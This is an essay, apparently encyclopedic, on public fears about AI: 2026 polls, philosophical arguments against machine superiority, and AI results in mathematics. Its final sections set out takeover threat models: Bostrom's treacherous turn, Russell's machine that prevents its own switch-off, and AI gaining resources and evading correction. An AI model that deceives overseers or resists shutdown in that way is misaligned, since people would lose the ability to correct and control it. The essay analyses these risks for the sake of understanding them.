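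Abdication, the third fear on Gilbert Burck's 1964 list, is among the most common. In April 2026, 57 percent of Americans were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, up ten points from a year earlier. Fewer were very concerned about privacy or jobs. In the ABC poll, 62 percent, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

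Burck thought this fear would no longer matter in practice once machines had better judgment than people. Most of the public seems to disagree. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March about relying on AI to read medical scans, and 81 percent wanted both an AI and a human, while 3 percent would rely on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, pointed out that most people would want the human involved even if the AI were proven more accurate. Some of them may have assumed that two readers catch more problems than one, and Burck could have accepted that reason for keeping the human.

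*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed by CBS News and YouGov in September 2026 worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using AI to harm others. O'Neill also concluded from Quinnipiac's autumn poll that people worry more about other people than about the machines.

### Does hearing the arguments change anyone's mind?

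*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines opinions before and after an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

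Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them.

The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. That makes the effect look bigger than it was, because a few people changing their minds can push a median into the next range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

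Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the event itself seems to have produced the difference. Perhaps newcomers had more to learn or fewer objections ready. Kestin and Soares suggest that people were really updating their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But skillful persuasion would have the same effect, even without good evidence.

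The study has serious limits, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares was testing the effect of his own talk, and the study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and 93 percent of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Some people may have felt they ought to sound more worried after listening to an hour of warnings. The second questionnaire came straight after the event, so the change may have worn off within a week.

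Still, a third of the audience raised their estimates after an hour of discussion. This counts against the idea that the fear comes only from old films and can't be changed by argument. It doesn't show that Soares's arguments were sound, since bad arguments can also persuade people.

### The politicians' response in autumn 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 percent said they had followed the news of AI companies asking for a slowdown. Fifty-five percent thought slowing down would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad.

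The wording of the question mattered here as well. When Politico polled people about a pause a few days earlier, 48 percent favored one and 31 percent wanted development to continue without slowing. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because they thought the country had to keep up with China.

The alarm crossed party lines. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban developing superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Donald Trump, also called for federal action. Little happened at first because the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

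Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and opposed slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. After meeting several technology executives at the White House, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In the Associated Press poll that October, 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including about half of Republicans.

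AI also became an election issue. The Los Angeles Times reported that data centers were a prominent issue in major races before the November 3 midterms. But few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI, so it was hard to say which party worry about AI would help.

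## The view that no machine can be our intellectual superior

A minority of Americans tell YouGov that AI is unlikely to become more intelligent than people. Some eminent philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists agree, and a few have claimed to prove it. If they are right, nobody needs to fear a takeover by smarter machines or a loss of standing.

Some people who hold this view believe there is intellectual work that no machine will ever do well. Others accept that a machine could do all of it, but would still refuse to call the machine intelligent. Yet a machine that outdid us at everything would have surpassed us even if it understood nothing, so anyone who wants to refute the claim that machines could outperform us has to find work that machines can't do.

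Alan Turing suspected that many people who hold this view start from the conclusion that machines can't surpass us. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he answered nine objections to the idea that machines can think. One was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we had better hope that they can't. He expected this feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most, and he thought it called for consolation more than refutation. The feeling may explain why the view is popular, but pointing this out doesn't answer people who have arguments for the view.

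### A machine does only what people tell it

The oldest argument comes from Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843), which describes the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. It could follow mathematical analysis, but it could not anticipate new truths.

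Computer makers later turned this idea into a slogan. Its most able defender was Arthur Samuel, whose own checkers program beat him. Samuel was answering Wiener (1960), who argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people should give up the idea that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Norbert Wiener pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. The programs often used unforeseen tactics and even weighed one advantage against another in an original way, so he concluded that their makers no longer fully controlled them.

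Samuel replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer supplied. Burck reported that one routine in Samuel's own program stored past positions and their outcomes, and another improved how it evaluated positions. Samuel thought the program won only because it could do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

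All this can be true without making people superior. In one sense Euclid's axioms contain every theorem of his geometry, but other people took centuries to derive some of them. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially likely to forget this, because they assume that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Machines often surprised him. He had written a short program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

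Another problem with the argument is that it would apply equally to people, who get their abilities from genes and teachers. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed that someone else planted. Samuel anticipated this reply and said that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and our actions are as mechanical as a machine's. But many philosophers think that a will can be real and still have causes, so they don't have to accept either option.

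Pupils can come to understand more than their teachers, which counts against Samuel's other reassurance, that the instructor must always understand more than the machine. His own program is weaker evidence against him than it looks, since it was not a great player. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, its famous game against Robert Nealey left the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored checkers for the next 25 years. Deep Blue is a better example, because nobody who worked on it could have beaten Kasparov in a match.

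Samuel allowed one exception. Someone might build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of its maker, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has copied a brain since then, but today's leading AI models are neural networks, descendants of the crude brain-inspired machines that Samuel's contemporaries were building. They acquire their abilities by adjusting huge numbers of connections through a training procedure that engineers write, without engineers specifying what the network learns. Turing had proposed something similar in 1950, which was to build a "child machine" and educate it. He expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside.

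Wiener had been much less worried in a 1952 essay, partly because he thought computers would always be very limited. Late in life, Samuel (1981) returned to this essay in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* and wrote that Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible, a mistake Samuel had also made.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from mathematical logic that no mind is a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person, even in principle.

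The argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements, so checking a proof is mechanical. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in this system."

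Suppose the system proved G. A system of this kind can represent the checking of its own proofs, so it could also prove that G is provable. That is the negation of G, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. Since G amounts to the claim that the system can't prove it, G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to machines in roughly the following steps:

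1. A machine has a definite number of rules and starting assumptions, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that this machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
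5. The same goes for any other machine, so no mind is a machine.

An obvious response is to give the machine G as an extra axiom, but that makes it a different machine, with a new sentence that it can't prove. Building in a procedure that keeps adding such sentences forever doesn't help either, because a finite rule has to specify the procedure, and Gödel's method works on the enlarged system too. Lucas compared the debate to a game in which his opponent names a machine and Lucas then finds something it can't do. The opponent may change the machine as often as he likes, and Lucas replies after each change.

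Critics have mostly attacked the third step. In *Minds and Machines* (1960), the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out that people can prove only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, which may be impossible to find out for a very complicated system. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the machine is supposed to be me, then I would have to know that my own reasoning is consistent.

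Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that we withdraw them when we notice them. He argued that an inconsistent system can prove any statement, but we aren't willing to assert every statement. He thought we were entitled to assume our own consistency, because we could hardly think without assuming it.

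This seems reasonable as a description of how people behave, but an assumption we can't do without may still be false. Lucas himself mentioned that naive set theory had seemed like common sense but turned out to contain contradictions. If a person may rely on an informal and fallible belief in their own consistency, it is also unfair to judge the machine only by what it can prove with certainty. Today's language models contradict themselves fairly often and correct some of their mistakes, much as people do. They can also go through Gödel's reasoning about a system that someone describes to them. No one could use that reasoning to produce a sentence and *see* that it was true but that one of these models couldn't prove it, because no one could establish that the model was consistent, and usually it isn't.

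In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that, after such objections, the argument shows at most that if I am a machine, I can't know which machine I am. This is an interesting result about self-knowledge, but it doesn't give people an advantage over machines.

In an early reply to Lucas, also titled *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley compared Lucas's argument to a conjuring trick. Whiteley's best-known counterexample is a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but it doesn't follow that they are cleverer than Lucas.

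The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tried to repair it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the repaired version, I suppose that I am a particular program, F. Because I trust my own mathematical reasoning, I must trust F, and also the larger system formed by adding to F the supposition that I am F. I can then see that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true, although the system can't prove it. But the system was meant to include everything I could see to be true on that supposition. Penrose concluded that I am not F, whatever program F may be.

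David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), argued that the contradiction in Penrose's argument comes from the assumption that I know my own reasoning to be sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a machine, so the argument gives no reason to conclude that I am not one.

Penrose also needed to explain how brains could do what computers can't. He proposed that brains use an undiscovered kind of quantum physics, which most physicists and neuroscientists doubt. Even if he were right, engineers might someday build a device that used the same physics.

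The most important reply concerning the fear of superior machines is Turing's, which predates Lucas's paper. Turing granted that each machine has questions it can't answer, but he noted that people get plenty of questions wrong too, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. There might always be another machine cleverer than that person. Lucas replied that this missed the point, because he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly all respects, and he called the question it can't answer "niggling" and even trivial. So even if Lucas's argument is sound, machines could surpass us at everything except recognizing certain peculiar sentences.

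### Skill and common sense

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, made a more practical objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that AI researchers had misunderstood how people think. They assumed that intelligence consists in following rules, perhaps unconsciously, and that a programmer could therefore find the rules and give them to a computer. Dreyfus thought that only beginners work like this. A student driver changes gear at the speed the instructor specified, while an experienced driver responds to the situation without consulting a rule.

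He also argued that every rule depends on a background of ordinary understanding that nobody can write down completely. AI researchers in the 1970s often discussed a children's story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Her friend Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Any child knows that "it" means the new kite. To work this out by following rules, a computer would need to know about presents, shops, what boys do with kites and why a boy who has one may not want another, and each of these facts has exceptions that take further facts to understand.

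Turing had considered an argument like this in 1950. He agreed that no rulebook could tell people what to do in every situation, and gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules that a person consciously follows from laws of nature that describe how the body behaves. The lack of a rulebook doesn't show that there are no such laws, and if there are, a person is a machine of some sort. Dreyfus could accept this, because he was attacking a method of building intelligent machines and didn't claim that brains break the laws of physics.

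Dreyfus's opponents were furious. The MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert wrote a long attack, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he complained that Dreyfus wrote technical nonsense in every paragraph. He also found Dreyfus's explanation of why computers could play checkers but not chess completely muddled. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess, which delighted his critics.

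On the main point, though, Dreyfus was mostly right. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense as rules, and it never worked well. They succeeded instead by training neural networks on enormous numbers of examples without giving them the rules, and current language models can easily handle the example of Jack's kite.

A machine can acquire skill by experience, much as Dreyfus thought people do, and this defeats the pessimistic conclusion that people drew from his work. But in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he also argued that a network that learns would generalize as we do only if it shared our sense of what is similar and what matters, and that for this it would probably need something like our bodies, needs and emotions. Language models have learned a lot about what matters to people from their writing, which he didn't expect. He may still be right about abilities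 that people rarely put into words, such as seeing how objects fit together.

### Machines that understand nothing

The Berkeley philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might do anything, but denied that it would understand what it was doing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because he would be running the program and still not understand any Chinese.

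Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that if he memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree. Turing would have thought that Searle's objection led to an absurdity. If good answers are not evidence of a mind, then I have very little evidence that other people have minds, since I can't feel what they feel. Searle could reply that other people have brains like mine.

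In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review of books that included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that it makes no sense to worry that superintelligent computers will decide to destroy us, because computers have no beliefs, desires or motives and so can't decide anything. In his view, when we say that a chess program wants to win, we are describing it from our own point of view, and nothing in the machine corresponds to the wanting.

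But a machine can be dangerous without understanding anything. A heat-seeking missile has no desires, but it still endangers a pilot because it turns when the plane turns. On Searle's account, Deep Blue had no wish to beat Kasparov, and it beat him anyway. People who fear a takeover can restate their premises without mental words by saying that the machine selects actions that make a certain result more likely, that it finds new ones when people get in its way, and that the result would be bad for us. Searle's arguments don't count against any of these premises. Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes didn't depend on machines having feelings either.

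Searle's argument is more convincing against the fear that a computer will become conscious and resent its owners. If he is right, the computer has no mind and so cannot resent anyone. His argument could also comfort someone who mainly worries about loss of standing, because a machine that understands nothing may not seem like much of a rival.

### Brains too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith made perhaps the most sweeping recent case for this view in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that a machine as intelligent as a person would have to reproduce what the human brain and nervous system do. These form a complex system, like the weather or an economy, in which the parts keep changing how they affect one another and the surroundings never stay the same. Scientists can describe such systems roughly, but have no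 mathematics that predicts their behavior accurately. Since everything that runs on a computer is mathematics, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer can do what the brain does, and that machines will not rule us because they will lack human-level intelligence and a will of their own.

Landgrebe and Smith are especially doubtful about machines that learn from examples. Such a machine works well when new cases resemble the ones it learned from, as photographs of cats mostly do. They deny that human life is like this. A conversation can turn to any subject, and what someone means depends on who they are talking to, what happened last week and what they hope to gain. No collection of past conversations is a fair sample of future ones, so they expected machines never to master conversation.

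They are right that nobody can write equations that predict a particular brain, but a machine may not need to match the brain to do its work. Turing answered a similar objection, that the nervous system is continuous while a digital computer moves in separate steps. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that also worked continuously. A digital computer couldn't predict what answer this machine would give for the value of pi, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 in suitable proportions, and it would be very hard to tell the two apart. Similarly, a forecaster who can't predict next month's weather can still simulate a realistic month of it. A machine that talks to people has to give good answers, but they don't have to be the ones a particular person would have given.

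Evolution is also a difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith. It produced human brains without any mathematical model of them, by keeping what worked. Training a network is in some ways similar, since engineers reward good results and don't need a theory of how the network gets them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that evolution used living cells and engineers have only arithmetic. But then they would need to show that arithmetic can't produce the same results, which doesn't follow from the brain's complexity.

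Their book came out at an unlucky time, a few months before ChatGPT. Within a few years, more than a billion people were using AI, many of them to hold conversations. One could still argue that no chatbot has *mastered* conversation as a close friend or a good negotiator has, but that claim is much weaker than the one in the book's title.

### Whether intelligence is one scale

In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1962), the computer scientist Paul Armer described intelligence as having many dimensions, and he rejected the idea that mice, people and machines could be ranked on a single scale. A person or a machine can have great ability in some dimensions and none in others. In 1962, computers were already ahead of people in arithmetic but far behind in nearly everything else.

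If intelligence has several dimensions, two minds often can't be ranked as they could be on a single scale. Suppose a machine is better than a person at mathematics but worse at reading diagrams. Neither is superior outright, because that would require being at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. We could average their scores, but the result would depend on how much weight we gave each dimension. Someone who gives most of the weight to mathematics will get a different winner from someone who gives it to reading diagrams.

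A single lasting weakness would stop a machine from being superior in *every* respect, which gives limited support to those who deny that machines will be our superiors. But the fear doesn't depend on machines being superior in every respect. Carlsmith's argument, for instance, requires only that they be better at the kinds of work that bring power. A machine that was best at all of those but bad at diagrams could still be very dangerous.

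A machine's weakness protects people only if they can exploit it, and sometimes they can. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, had won 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs in the world. Pelrine had learned to exploit a weakness found by another computer program, in which the Go program failed to detect that its opponent was slowly surrounding a group of its stones. But people had been losing to such programs for years before anyone found this weakness.

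Armer also collected bad arguments against intelligent machines. One was to demand that a machine prove Fermat's last theorem before anyone called it intelligent. No one proved the theorem until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s, so by this standard no mathematician in 1962 was intelligent. People who argue this way compare the machine with something better than any person, then conclude that people are superior to it.

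Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humor, falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims. He supposed they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for only one purpose. He compared this to the way English children conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

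### The record at the end of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because Lovelace, Lucas, Penrose and the people who brought up Fermat all chose it to make their case. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July someone had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the result also settles two other central problems of analysis. In November the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, was proved with AI. Many mathematicians had considered it the most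 important open problem in their subject.

That is enough to refute Lovelace's claim that a machine can't anticipate new mathematical truths, at least as a claim about machines in general. People still chose some of the problems and built the models, but they didn't put the proofs in, except in the sense in which Euclid put in his theorems. It also counts against Samuel's explanation that machines beat people just by unimaginative search at high speed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

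The demand for a proof of Fermat's last theorem is now pointless too. Someone could instead demand a solution to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which was still open in early December. But no human has solved that either, so the new demand would repeat the mistake Armer complained about.

These results don't conflict with the Gödel argument, so it survives in a technical sense. In principle a computer could find any provable theorem by listing every possible proof in order of length, and neither Lucas nor Penrose denied this. But the list is far too long. Turing observed that each stage of a proof allows many next steps, and that choosing well among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". It is now hard to believe, as one still could a few years ago, that this kind of choice needs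 an insight that only people have. The day after the models found OpenAI's October proof, which mathematicians had sought since 1991, the company's team put it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof therefore lies entirely inside a formal system, where Lucas thought machines were at their weakest.

Searle could still say that the models understood nothing about prime numbers, and no proof, however brilliant, would show that he was wrong. For the same reason, we can't use his argument to predict what machines will be unable to do. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model the brain accurately hasn't been refuted either, but a machine clearly doesn't need such a model to do first-rate mathematics.

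The best evidence for the other side comes from much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models each answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on slightly different versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

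These failures fit what Dreyfus would have predicted, since seeing is a skill that people learn with their bodies and can hardly explain. They also support Armer, because if intelligence were a single scale, it would be very odd for a machine to be good enough for the hardest problems in mathematics and still misread a simple picture. Kelly and colleagues think that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and hide its worst, which should matter to anyone who puts a model in charge of something important.

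So it would be wrong to say that machines already surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. But the view here is that they never will, and present failures give it little support unless we have reason to think they are permanent. The exam makes the models look worse at easy questions than they usually are, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. The best models now answer nearly all of the exam's questions correctly.

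## The view that superior machines would endanger humanity

Turing thought that if people could build machines able to think, we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio program The '51 Society, Turing (1951) said the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

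Turing's tone was light, and some readers have treated the passage as a joke, but it is still an argument. It has a large gap, because he explained why the machines would be able to take control, but not why they would do so. Nor did he explain why we would be worse off afterward, since the machines might look after us, as they do in Butler's letter.

In 1960, Norbert Wiener argued that a machine can cause trouble by pursuing a purpose that is not quite what people meant to give it. He imagined a machine that plans a war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a victory differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win under those rules and sacrifice the country. So if we use a machine that we can't effectively interfere with once it has started, he argued, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

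Giving a machine the wrong purpose matters much less if people can stop it in time. Wiener doubted that they could, because machines act so much faster than we do. He compared us to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. He also thought that people, like slave owners before them, wanted a servant who was both highly intelligent and completely obedient, and that these two qualities don't go together.

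### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares

The most influential modern statement of the fear is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a harmless-sounding goal could be as deadly as a hostile one. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paper clips as possible would have a use for all the matter it could get, including the matter in our bodies. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or change its goals, and would stop behaving well once they couldn't. We should therefore expect both safe and dangerous machines to behave well in tests, which makes the danger hard to rule out by testing but also makes the theory hard to refute.

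In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell blames the danger on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that because we can't specify what we want completely and correctly, a capable enough machine will pursue something else. Many of his colleagues told him that we could always switch it off. He replied that a superintelligent machine would anticipate this and prevent it in order to achieve its objective. Russell thinks engineers can reduce the danger by replacing the standard model, preferably with machines that remain unsure what people want and therefore let people correct them.

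In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Because engineers train a modern AI instead of writing its goals, nobody knows what goals it will end up with. Evolution similarly favored ancestors who had children, yet it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the machine would kill us. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves either, but can predict who will win. They want governments to stop the research worldwide.

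Some of the field's founders share at least part of this fear. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Geoffrey Hinton used an official interview for his Nobel Prize in physics to warn about losing control over beings more intelligent than humans.

### The argument in steps

These writers disagree about a good deal, but most of them fill out the bare claim that smarter machines will take over in roughly this way:

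1. People will build machines that surpass them at nearly all the work that brings power. (Capability)
2. Nobody will know how to give these machines exactly the goals that people would want them to have. (Aims)
3. Whatever goals the machines have instead, they will usually achieve more if they gain resources and keep people from correcting them or switching them off. (Aims)
4. The machines will be able to do this even if people resist. (Capability)
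5. They will do it before people notice the problem and fix it. (Speed)

If all of this is true, people will lose control of their future. They may well die too, because they use land and energy that the machines could use for something else.

Besides the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the argument needs the premise about speed, that machines would become too powerful to stop before people could correct their mistakes. People have made cars and airplanes safer by studying crashes, and they could do the same with AI if they survived the early mistakes. The premise would hold if there were an intelligence explosion, but also if a machine improved more slowly and hid its intentions well enough.

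The psychologist Steven Pinker expects advanced societies to deal with the danger because they have a culture of safety. Russell answered that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what might go wrong, which is what he was doing. This is a good reply to anyone who wants Russell to stop giving warnings, but Pinker could still be right that engineers will solve the problem.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put the premises about aims into mathematical form. They compare two machines that don't know what their designer wants. One also knows nothing about the world, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. It is useless, but it leaves the world about as good as it was. The other understands the world thoroughly and pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. It rearranges everything and leaves almost nothing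 the designer values. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

Let *r*\* stand for what the designer really values and *r̂* for the goal that the machine receives. *r̂* can be a good substitute only if the designer has conveyed enough information about *r*\*, measured in bits. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable machine that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. In one example, a coding agent runs a power grid and earns its reward partly by keeping outages rare. An incompetent agent would hardly get a software change accepted, but a brilliant one might discover that outages are rare when the grid supplies almost nobody.

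The result supports Wiener's view that the danger comes from competence. It applies to goals that machines learn from human feedback as well as goals that programmers write by hand. But it assumes that the goal is fixed and concerns only outcomes, and that the machine pursues it as far as it can. An AI that learns to imitate people has a different kind of objective, and people can keep revising a machine's goal. According to the paper, limiting a machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces something valuable.

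### People and gorillas

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. Bostrom argued that our survival would depend on a superintelligence in the same way, and Russell called this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019).

The comparison supports the premises about capability quite well, since it shows that a more intelligent species can dominate a stronger one and do it great harm without hating it. Russell adds that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, which hasn't given them any control over what happens to them.

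A lone person in the forest, though, has little power over gorillas. People dominate other animals because they cooperate and build on what earlier generations learned, so being clever may not be enough. But an AI can learn from nearly everything people have written, and its owners can run many copies of it at once.

The analogy is much weaker when applied to the machines' aims. Humans evolved without anyone making sure they would be good for gorillas, and they competed with other animals for land and food. People design machines, test them and try to sell the ones that customers like. This makes an AI more like a dog, since breeders kept the animals that got along with people. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that training gives engineers much less control over a machine's goals than the word "design" suggests. Breeders are also more intelligent than dogs, so they can deal with the occasional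 bad dog.

Even gorillas have not all fared badly, since conservationists have helped mountain gorillas recover from a few hundred to more than a thousand. The comparison with gorillas gives us good reason to think we would depend on superior machines, but how the machines would treat us depends on their goals, and we can't learn much about those from gorillas.

### Four ways to survive

Critics often call stories of AI destroying humanity speculative. *AI Survival Stories*, a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replies that stories of survival are speculative too, and describes four main ways humanity could survive. Progress in AI may stall because the science is too hard, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals may give it no reason to destroy us. Otherwise, people must reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy us.

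The paper finds problems with each. Companies are putting enormous amounts of money and talent into AI, and millions of machines only as intelligent as humans might be dangerous enough. A ban would have to hold everywhere, but every country would gain by breaking it. An AI's goals could be safe without being benevolent, since an AI that cared only about mathematics might leave us alone. But even that AI would need energy and might resist our attempts to control it, and if it did leave us alone, companies would build a more useful one.

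Oversight has to work for the next few thousand years, the period the paper covers. Suppose the chance of a disastrous failure is only 0.1 percent a year. Over 2,000 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. This assumes that oversight never improves, but according to the paper, new and more powerful systems will also keep creating new dangers.

The paper estimates the overall risk by multiplying four probabilities: that progress doesn't stall, that a ban fails, that the machines' goals turn out unsafe, and that oversight fails. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened. If all four are 0.5, the risk is 6.25 percent, and if all four are 0.9, it is about 66 percent. The table shows the chances of success the paper considers for each way of avoiding the danger, assuming that those to its left have failed.

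| Outlook | Progress stalls | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Mostly trusts safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Mostly trusts a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The paper concludes that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. To get the risk down to 5 percent, someone who is 80 percent sure that progress will stall or stop still has to be 75 percent sure that safe goals or oversight will prevent destruction if progress continues.

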